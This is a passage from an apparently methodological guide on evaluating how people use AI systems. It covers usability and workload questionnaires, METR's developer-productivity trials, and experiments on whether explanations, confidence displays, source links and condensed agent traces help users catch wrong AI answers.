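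Variation between runs adds more noise. Two clerks can type the same request and get different drafts, so a clerk who does badly may have been unlucky. The evaluator should save exactly what each person saw and later rerun a sample of the requests several times. A single success can also be misleading. If an agent handles one kind of claim correctly in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent, it has only a 33% chance of doing so five times in a row (0.8⁵).

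The number of attempts is how many times a person asks before accepting a result or giving up. Restarting from scratch counts as another attempt. A high number on tasks that people eventually complete suggests they are guessing what the system needs. For agents, Shome and colleagues also recommend recording how often the agent stalls without detecting it and how long users take to recover.

Timing should start when the person begins writing the request and end when they accept the result. It has to include checking and repair:

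time with AI = instructing + waiting + checking + (share of results needing repair × repair time)

Suppose someone needs 20 minutes to write a summary by hand. With an AI system, they spend 2 minutes on the request, 1 minute waiting and 9 minutes checking, and 40% of drafts need 20 minutes of repair. The average is 2 + 1 + 9 + 0.4 × 20 = 20 minutes, so the system saves no time, even though a complete draft appears after 3 minutes.

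Some of the work of checking an AI's output may fall to people other than its user. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied records of software work at 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but colleagues took longer to review the code, and more of it needed revision. As a result, only part of the gain reached the finished software, and an evaluator who timed just the programmers would have overstated the benefit.

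The evaluator measures the errors left in the result by comparing what the user accepted with an answer key, preferably counting serious errors separately from trivial ones. This count also helps in interpreting completion rate and time, because a clerk who approves every draft unread will have a perfect completion rate and a very short average time. The benefits office allows four minutes per draft, so it should treat a much lower average as an improvement only if clerks still catch the incorrect drafts.

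### The System Usability Scale

After the tasks, most evaluators hand out a questionnaire. The System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke created in 1986 at the computer company DEC, has ten statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favorable and the even-numbered ones unfavorable, so the scoring has to reverse half of the answers:

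SUS = 2.5 × [sum of (answer − 1) for odd items + sum of (5 − answer) for even items]

Here is one clerk's sheet, with the statements shortened:

| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. Needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. Easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. Would need technical help | 3 | 2 |
| 5. Functions fit together well | 3 | 2 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
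| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 4 | 3 |
| 8. Cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9. Felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10. Had a lot to learn first | 3 | 2 |

The odd items give 14 points and the even items 13, so the score is 27 × 2.5 = 67.5. It only makes sense in comparison with other scores, and isn't a percentage. MeasuringU, a usability research firm with data on hundreds of products, puts the average at 68, so this clerk rated the agent almost exactly average. A score of 75 would be better than 73% of those in the firm's database. The office's pass mark, an average of 70 across all 20 clerks, is therefore only slightly above what ordinary software achieves. A single sheet means little, because changing one answer by one step moves the score by 2.5 points, which could take this clerk's score from 67.5 to 70.

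The SUS has no item about whether the results were right. Because item 9 asks about confidence, a clerk who feels sure about wrong drafts will raise the agent's score. Item 6 is ambiguous for AI because one person may take "inconsistency" to mean a confusing layout and another to mean answers that change from run to run. MeasuringU's *5 Ways to Use the System Usability Scale (SUS)* points out that the SUS is also unlikely to reveal what needs fixing. The think-aloud recordings are much better for that.

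The participants in the agent study gave high scores in spite of all the barriers:

| Task | Operator | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a holiday | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Spending $2,000 | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Making slides | 69.8 | 90.6 |

All six averages are above 68, although nearly half of the participants had run into an operational error. Shome and colleagues think both the praise and the problems were genuine, but suggest that novelty may have made people generous. The better agent also depended on the task. Manus scored about 21 points higher for slides and 11 lower for holidays, so an overall average for either product would have hidden what it was good at. Only 9 to 13 people rated each combination, too few to detect modest differences.

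### Workload and chatbot questionnaires

A system can be easy to learn and still be exhausting to supervise. To measure workload, evaluators often use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA's Ames Research Center developed with the help of more than 40 laboratory simulations. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and their own performance, where 0 is perfect and 100 is failure. They then go through all 15 possible pairs and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick something is its weight:

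workload = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

Suppose a clerk rates mental demand 70 (weight 5), effort 60 (4), time pressure 55 (3), frustration 45 (2), performance 30 (1) and physical demand 10 (0). The weighted score is 875 / 15, or about 58. Many evaluators skip the pairwise comparisons that set the weights and average the six ratings, which would give 45. Either version is usable, but an evaluator can't compare scores across the two.

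The score is most useful for comparing conditions, such as the same clerks working with and without the agent. A lower score isn't always better. If mental demand drops and clerks also start missing more errors, they have probably stopped checking.

There are also questionnaires for conversational AI. Simone Borsci and colleagues developed and validated the Chatbot Usability Scale, which has eleven items on topics such as conversation quality, privacy and response time. It would suit a chatbot that answers claimants' questions better than an agent that drafts decisions, because much of an agent's work happens outside the conversation.

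### Felt benefit and measured benefit

People can also be wrong about whether a system saves them time. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 16 programmers. They had worked for an average of five years on their projects, which were mature, open-source and averaged over a million lines of code.

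The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each one. Because they had defined the tasks before the flip, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, along with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

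The researchers measured the change in working time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

They adjusted this for how difficult the developers had expected each job to be, since the jobs with AI happened to be slightly harder.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
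| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

For a job that took 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, but AI had raised it to 119. Their forecasts for individual jobs correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, and the measured times came from their own reports on each job, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. They misjudged the difference AI made, which is harder to judge because nobody does the same job both with and without it.

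Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for responses and review the output. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that the AI was less useful to them than it would be to a newcomer.

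The 19% figure is weak evidence about other programmers or later AI. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, which covers only uncertainty about this group. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, assumed that the effect varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. It estimated that repeat trials could find anything from a 55% reduction in time to a 193% increase. The gap between felt and measured benefit also comes from only 16 people, but it was about 40 percentage points, and they mistook a slowdown for a speedup.

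### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the trial had produced an unreliable signal. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR believes the true gains were probably larger than these estimates.

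METR (2026) found that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part in its study because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed.

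For example, suppose a developer has 100 jobs of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The true average saving is 23%. If the developer submits all of the first 60 jobs to the trial but only 10 of the other 40, the trial will find a saving of about 11%, even with perfect randomization. Randomizing the submitted jobs makes the comparison fair for those jobs, but it doesn't correct for the ones left out.

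The data contain a hint of this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall but 12% on jobs that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the kind they were most likely to hold back.

Other changes make the two trials hard to compare. METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long a job had taken. Some also did more thorough work in one condition than the other, for example by writing more tests.

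METR is considering several remedies, including shorter trials with better pay and giving everyone the same task. It could also assign each developer to use AI on every task or on none. This would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the tool, but those who dislike working without AI would have even more reason not to take part.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave everyone AI, so participants had less reason to refuse. They had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The design can only compare models with each other, so an office could use it to choose between two agents but not to decide whether to buy one at all, which requires a comparison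 with people working without one. A single task may also favor one of the models.

Surveys remain the cheapest alternative. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before, such as a dashboard that would have taken days to build but hardly matters to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could inspect the published work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

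### When satisfaction is worth measuring

Measuring satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring time or accuracy, but it helps predict whether people will use a system. MeasuringU finds that SUS scores account for 30% to 50% of the variation in how likely people are to recommend a product. Bentley University's *What every client should know about SUS scores* suggests that higher scores can also predict revenue growth, but it relies on a small set of software companies whose growth also depended on many other things.

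Heavy use of a tool shows that people like it, but not that it makes them faster. Some developers in METR's first trial said that working with AI took less effort, which may be a good enough reason to use it even if the work takes longer. By the second trial, some would rather turn down paid work than give up AI.

Satisfaction matters most when people are free to ignore the system. Evaluators can also use it to choose between two systems that do equally well on time and errors. They shouldn't use it to choose how a system presents its reasoning, because the format people prefer may not be the one that helps them find the most mistakes. After release, usage logs can show whether people who said they liked the system keep using it.

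Clerks in the benefits office have to open every draft, but nobody can make them consider it carefully. A clerk who finds the agent tiresome can glance at the draft and confirm the decision they had already made. If most clerks do this, the office will pay £8 per claim for drafts that don't affect decisions, even if the drafts are accurate.

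## Testing whether explanations help users judge an answer

The benefits office's agent gives reasons for every decision it drafts. The office hopes the reasons will help clerks notice wrong drafts, but clerks might also accept a wrong draft because its reasons are well written. To find out which effect is stronger, an evaluator has to show people a mix of right and wrong answers and count how many of each they accept.

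### Shown, faithful and useful

An evaluator should ask separately whether the system shows an explanation, whether the explanation is faithful (true to how the system reached its answer), and whether it helps the user judge that answer.

Users can see whether a system gives an explanation, but they can't always tell what kind it is. Reasoning models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary instead of the trace itself.

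Researchers can test faithfulness without users. For example, they can add a hint to a question, confirm that it changes the model's answer, and check whether the trace mentions it. Palod and colleagues cite several studies in which traces were not always faithful, and others in which the correctness of the trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. Many explanations aren't even meant to be faithful. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a chatbot's usual supporting details are reasons to think the answer is correct, not a description of why the model gave it.

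Only a test with people can show whether an explanation helps them judge an answer, because a faithful explanation may not help and an unfaithful one may. If the agent truthfully reports that it used the March payslip, this helps only a clerk who knows that the rules call for February's. A list of possible flaws written by a different model can be useful even though it is not a faithful explanation, since it may happen to include the real flaw.

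Users are also poor judges of faithfulness. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of the real traces, but for 83.0% of the justifications a different model wrote afterwards.

### Setting up the experiment

The basic experiment uses a set of answers that the evaluator knows to be right or wrong, usually half right and half wrong. Participants judge whether each answer is right, one at a time, without knowing how many are wrong. The evaluator randomly assigns some participants to see only the answers and others to see the explanations as well.

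The test needs plenty of wrong answers, because people who accept everything from a nearly perfect system will be right nearly every time. The group without explanations matters because people can often tell something about whether an answer is right from the answer alone. Paying participants for accurate judgments gives them a reason to read carefully. Palod and colleagues paid a fixed $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

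The participants' knowledge also affects the result. Unless the system is meant for experts, the most informative participants know enough about the subject to follow an explanation but still need one because they can't solve the problem themselves.

For each group, the evaluator should report the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of wrong answers that they accepted. A useful explanation widens the gap between the two shares. An explanation that raises both by the same amount makes people accept more answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

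### More agreement, same accuracy

The finding that explanations can raise agreement without raising accuracy goes back to Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They noticed that the earlier studies that found benefits from explanations had mostly used an AI that was much more accurate than the people. In one of these, people working alone detected fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, and 75% with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone scored 87%. In such a study, anything that makes people accept more of the AI's answers will raise their accuracy, even if it gives them no information about which answers are right.

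Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems about as accurate as their participants. Participants decided whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the law school admission test. They earned more for better answers and learned after each one whether they had been right. Some saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the recommendation. About 100 people took part in each condition.

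On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% with highlights as well. Adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, even when a person had written the explanations. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly canceled out. On the book reviews, however, the highlights improved accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

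*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) also raised early doubts about explanations, finding that people preferred the less useful of two kinds. Its 102 participants judged whether plates of food contained more than a certain share of fat, with help from a simulated AI that was right three-quarters of the time. The AI explained its answers with either a list of the ingredients it had recognized or pictures of four similar plates. Explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74%. Most participants preferred the list (63%) and trusted it more (65%), but when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly only 48% of the time with the list, compared with 63% with the pictures.

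The same researchers showed that two common shortcuts can mislead. One is to ask people to predict what the AI will decide instead of making the decision themselves. When another 183 participants did this, they preferred the pictures and did equally well with both kinds of explanation, so the test missed the difference that mattered. The other shortcut is to have people think aloud. Eight of the 11 people who did this preferred the pictures, perhaps because talking made them think harder about the explanations. That possible effect and the slower pace are both reasons for the office's clerks to work through the test claims in silence.

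### Five ways to present the same answer

Palod and colleagues applied the basic experiment to the explanations that current language models give with their answers. They took physics, chemistry and math problems from the very hard entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants were high school graduates, who could be expected to follow an explanation but not to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four varied.

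Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
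| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of the answers a person accepts that are in fact wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

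Palod and colleagues claim more than their figures support. They conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They write that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust, but false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They also write that only two-sided arguments led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, but summaries did too, to a lesser extent.

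People judged answers with 60.4% accuracy whether they saw full traces or two-sided arguments. With either format, they accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 6 points when they saw no explanation. Compared with two-sided arguments, traces made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, but no better at telling them apart.

The sample is also too small to establish which condition worked best, since each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. The two-sided group accepted wrong answers 7 percentage points less often than the group without explanations, but the margin of error is about 14 points either way. That margin is too narrow, because the calculation treats four judgments by one person as if they came from four people. Traces raised the acceptance of right answers by about 15 points, with a margin of 13, and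 this is the difference least likely to be due to chance. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

There are other reasons to be cautious about two-sided arguments. Bansal and colleagues tested a version that highlighted evidence for both answers, with about 100 people per condition, and it didn't significantly improve accuracy either. A model told to argue against a correct answer also has to produce objections, even if the solution has no errors. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the case against a correct answer to a calculus problem consists mostly of mistakes that someone could have made but the model hadn't. Objections like these may explain why people rejected more right answers with two-sided arguments than with traces.

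The best format may also depend on what people know. Participants who thought they could solve a problem with more time judged 64.0% of answers correctly with two-sided arguments and 47.4% with no explanation. Those who said they already knew the solution judged 61.5% correctly with two-sided arguments and 80.0% with no explanation. These subgroups are even smaller, so the figures are best treated as a reason to record familiarity with the problem in larger studies.

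Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which traces helped them. They judged 55.8% of answers correctly when they called the trace helpful, compared with 66.7% when they called it unhelpful. They also accepted the answer more often when they called the trace helpful (86.7% versus 35.6%).

### Why false trust depends on the AI's accuracy

False trust of over 40% sounds alarming, but half of the answers in the experiment were wrong. If the AI is right a share *p* of the time, and people accept a share *r* of right answers and *w* of wrong ones, then:

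false trust = (1 − p) × w / [(1 − p) × w + p × r]

A second table in the paper gives slightly different figures from the first. They imply that people with traces accepted 76% of right answers and about 55% of wrong ones, while people with two-sided arguments accepted 68% and 47%. With an AI that is right half the time, false trust is 42.1% for traces and 40.9% for two-sided arguments. Suppose instead that the AI gives 10,000 answers, of which 9,000 are right, and that people accept the same shares as before:

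| | Full traces | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 9,000) | 6,840 | 6,093 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 1,000) | 553 | 469 |
| False trust | 7.5% | 7.1% |

False trust is now much lower in both columns, although people are no better at judging answers. The false trust measure also obscures a large practical difference. With two-sided arguments, people accept 84 fewer wrong answers but reject 747 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is about nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which could well be true for a drug dose but is unlikely to be for a restaurant recommendation.

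An evaluator who reports only false trust therefore can't show whether the people were careful or the AI was accurate. The report needs both acceptance rates and the AI's accuracy. The calculation for 10,000 answers is only a rough forecast, because people who notice that an AI is usually right will probably accept more of its answers, including wrong ones.

The benefits office has the same problem. Its pass mark allows false trust of at most 10%. If clerks accepted every draft unread, false trust would equal the agent's error rate, so an agent with 90% accuracy would pass. The office should also report what share of the wrong drafts its clerks accepted.

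### Planted errors

Asking people to accept or reject an answer is a crude test of understanding, because they can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. A stricter test is to ask them to locate a planted error. The evaluator starts with a correct answer and explanation, introduces one error, and has someone check that there are no others. The evaluator must also include some answers with no errors to count false alarms.

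*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) used this procedure to compare six formats for presenting a model's reasoning. The researchers had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in all six formats and kept 27 problems for which every version reached the right answer. They planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some versions of nine of these problems.

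Fifty people recruited in university classes each checked one problem in all six formats, some with errors and some without. They could pick the step they thought was wrong, say there was no error, or say they couldn't tell. At the end, they chose their favorite format.

| Format | Chose it as favorite | Located the planted error | Raised a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
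| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for finding errors. People located 57.1% of the errors in it. They located far more in the two formats tied for second in popularity, with 95.5% in plain step-by-step reasoning and 90.5% in the series of smaller questions. Popularity was therefore an unreliable guide to how well a format helped people find errors.

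Each person saw a given format only once, either with or without an error, so each percentage is based on roughly two dozen people. The 38-point gap between plain reasoning and plans is probably too large to be due to chance, but the difference in false alarms between plain reasoning and smaller questions is only about two people versus five. The comparison also isn't perfectly even, because the researchers planted errors in the factual problems for only two formats, the smaller questions and the template.

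*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) found a similar mismatch. Eighty people checked four solutions to math word problems, two of which contained the model's own mistakes. One group saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning, while the other saw it divided into self-contained steps, with links that highlighted which steps depended on which. People rated the new design as more useful and easier to use, but judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for the ordinary version. That difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the new design improved accuracy. The structured solutions were also about three times as long.

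The benefits office plants errors in three of each clerk's five extra drafts. These should be errors that would change the decision, such as entering weekly wages as monthly. The office's pass mark counts only the errors found, so a clerk who said every draft was wrong would get full marks. Clerks should therefore have to point to the mistake, and the office should report how many of the 40 sound drafts they flagged.

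Even then, the test will probably overstate how well clerks catch errors. Clerks who find errors in most of the drafts they check will stay more alert than clerks who rarely find one. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes, which tend to fit in with the rest of the text. The office can check for this by counting how many of the agent's real errors its clerks accepted in the 400 test claims. Neither test covers the record of a long series of actions, where a clerk first has to work out which steps to look at.

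### Stated confidence

A system can also show how sure it is of an answer, which can help users only if the stated confidence is related to accuracy. An evaluator can check this without a user study by grouping answers by confidence and comparing the share that are right in each group. If 90% of "high confidence" answers and 60% of "low confidence" answers are right, users can use the labels to decide which answers to check more closely, but they can't if both figures are 80%.

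*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence reflects how firmly it is committed to an answer more than whether the answer is right. This matters because people use confidence to decide how much to check. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), one participant said a confidence rating would help determine "how much research I should put in myself". Participants could tolerate low confidence in a right answer, but said that high confidence in a wrong one would discourage them from using the system.

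Showing users more detail about a model's confidence doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web and follow links. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on the individual words the model was less sure of.

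Shading individual words to show the model's confidence made people agree with the model more often. Confidence scores for the whole answer or for each step didn't, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also did less outside checking, as if the scores were a substitute. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The researchers deliberately did not select answers with good confidence estimates, because real models are often overconfident when they are wrong. This makes the result realistic for that model, but it doesn't show what people would do with accurate scores. The word shading used the model's internal probabilities, while the other displays used numbers the model gave when asked, so some of the differences between groups may come from the numbers themselves and not from how they were displayed.

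Bansal and colleagues had more success with confidence scores, which they first adjusted to match how often the AI was right. On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence score did better than people working alone. However, the study had no group that saw the recommendation without the score, so the score may account for only part of the improvement.

Explaining the AI's confidence seems to add little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations of the AI's uncertainty or verdict changed neither how confident people were in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. General warnings don't help people pick out wrong answers if they only make people distrust every answer equally. In an experiment in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 500 people considered using language models for health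 information. Warnings about the risks lowered their trust but didn't make them more confident about deciding when to rely on the models.

### Links to sources

There is better evidence for source links. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search for themselves. The last column shows the average of participants' accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

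| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Participants accepted most of the wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's mistakes often matched what participants already believed. Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. On average, they rated the justifications for both at 5.5 out of 7. Links alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. When Theta also gave an explanation, much of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers disappeared.

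People did accept fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which happened in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. One placed more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. An explanation is more useful if it includes figures that the reader can check against each other, which a smoother summary might leave out.

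The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of sources chatbots provide. Participants opened at least one link in only 22% to 28% of cases. They received a flat fee, so a bonus for accuracy might have led to more checking. A clerk who has to sign the decision also has more reason to open the links than someone answering trivia questions.

Making sources easier to see doesn't guarantee that people will read them. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, had 372 people write short essays with a chatbot that displayed its sources in one of four ways. Participants moved the mouse over source cards about 33 times on average when the cards sat in a sidebar next to the text, and about 5 times when they were in a list that people had to open. Yet in all four designs, people clicked through to the full source less than once per exchange, and the design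 had no significant effect on trust. The chatbot's answers contained no planted errors, so the experiment can't show which design would have helped people catch one.

The benefits office could test this by linking each figure in a draft to the document it came from. In some of the drafts with planted errors, the linked payslip would show a different wage from the one in the draft. The office could record whether the clerk opened the payslip and whether they noticed the difference. If few clerks open the payslip, the office could try displaying it beside the draft. If they open it but still miss the difference, the office could highlight the line with the wage.

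## Testing whether users can check an agent's work

The agent may have opened a dozen documents, copied figures between them and filled in whatever was missing before the benefits office's clerks see a draft. Most agents show a trace, a record of their reasoning and actions, so that users can check these steps.

### Why agents are harder to check than answers

Traces are long, and an error in one small step can spoil the result. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a run with no mistakes is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about one run in three contains an error. If a run has one wrong step and the user checks ten of the 40 steps at random, the chance of including the wrong one is 25%. Real users check the steps where they expect trouble, which improves their chances only if the wrong step looks suspicious.

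Agents are also slow enough that people do something else while they wait, then come back to a finished result and a trace they haven't followed. The trace lists what the agent did, so it may not show sources the agent never opened or questions it never asked.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a hidden assumption. The agent in the study had to price family visits to two Seattle attractions that charge Washington State residents less. The children's museum lists all its prices on one page, and the agent consistently assumed that the user lived in the state. The aquarium's website has a box for residents to tick, and there the agent consistently assumed that the user lived elsewhere. It seems to have taken the easiest path through each website.

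### What people missed while the agent worked

The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that operates a web browser. Users can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. Its trace contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

Twelve employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents but new to this one, gave it three tasks at once. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so the failure rates are not typical of the agent's work. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

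| Task | Wrong results | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 | The trace listed three items, but the cart held two |
| Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetizers |
| Compare annual aquarium passes with day tickets | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's ticket price it couldn't find |

These results are for the person and agent together, after the person had every chance to step in. The agent estimated the child's price in six of the aquarium attempts. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The aquarium's prices change from day to day, and these participants disagreed about whether to use the average, highest or weekend price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption about residency. The agent had prompted one, and the other happened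 to be watching at the right moment.

Many participants focused on the final answer or opened the trace only when something looked odd. This is quick, but it misses any error that produces a plausible number. Some people noticed a problem but did not act on it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, which they said "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway.

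### Shorter versions of the trace

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three ways of condensing it. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text justified the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, followed by the agent's assumptions.

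Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, judged finished agent runs as if they had assigned the tasks themselves and just returned. Each format had three tasks, two with wrong results and one with a correct result. Participants could also answer that they had too little information, and the researchers counted that answer as correct for some tasks.

| Format | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time |
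|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but each format had its own tasks, so its tasks may have been easier. People's written reasons are better evidence. Those who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's steps seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page, and a flowchart shows the plan much more clearly than the misreading. Other people were reassured just because evidence was present, and some didn't look at every screenshot.

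The specification, by contrast, showed what the agent had failed to find, which one participant valued highly, but people struggled to connect it with what the agent had done. They went back to the original trace eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. On average, participants liked the original trace least of the four displays, but the eight who also ranked the displays for checking the agent's work put it first.

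### Faster checking, but just as many missed errors

For a more controlled test, the researchers combined the original trace with a specification. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Clicking a requirement or an assumption showed the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four results with this display and four with the original trace. Half of the results were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could search the web themselves.

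| Measure | Original trace | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence when people accepted a right result (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

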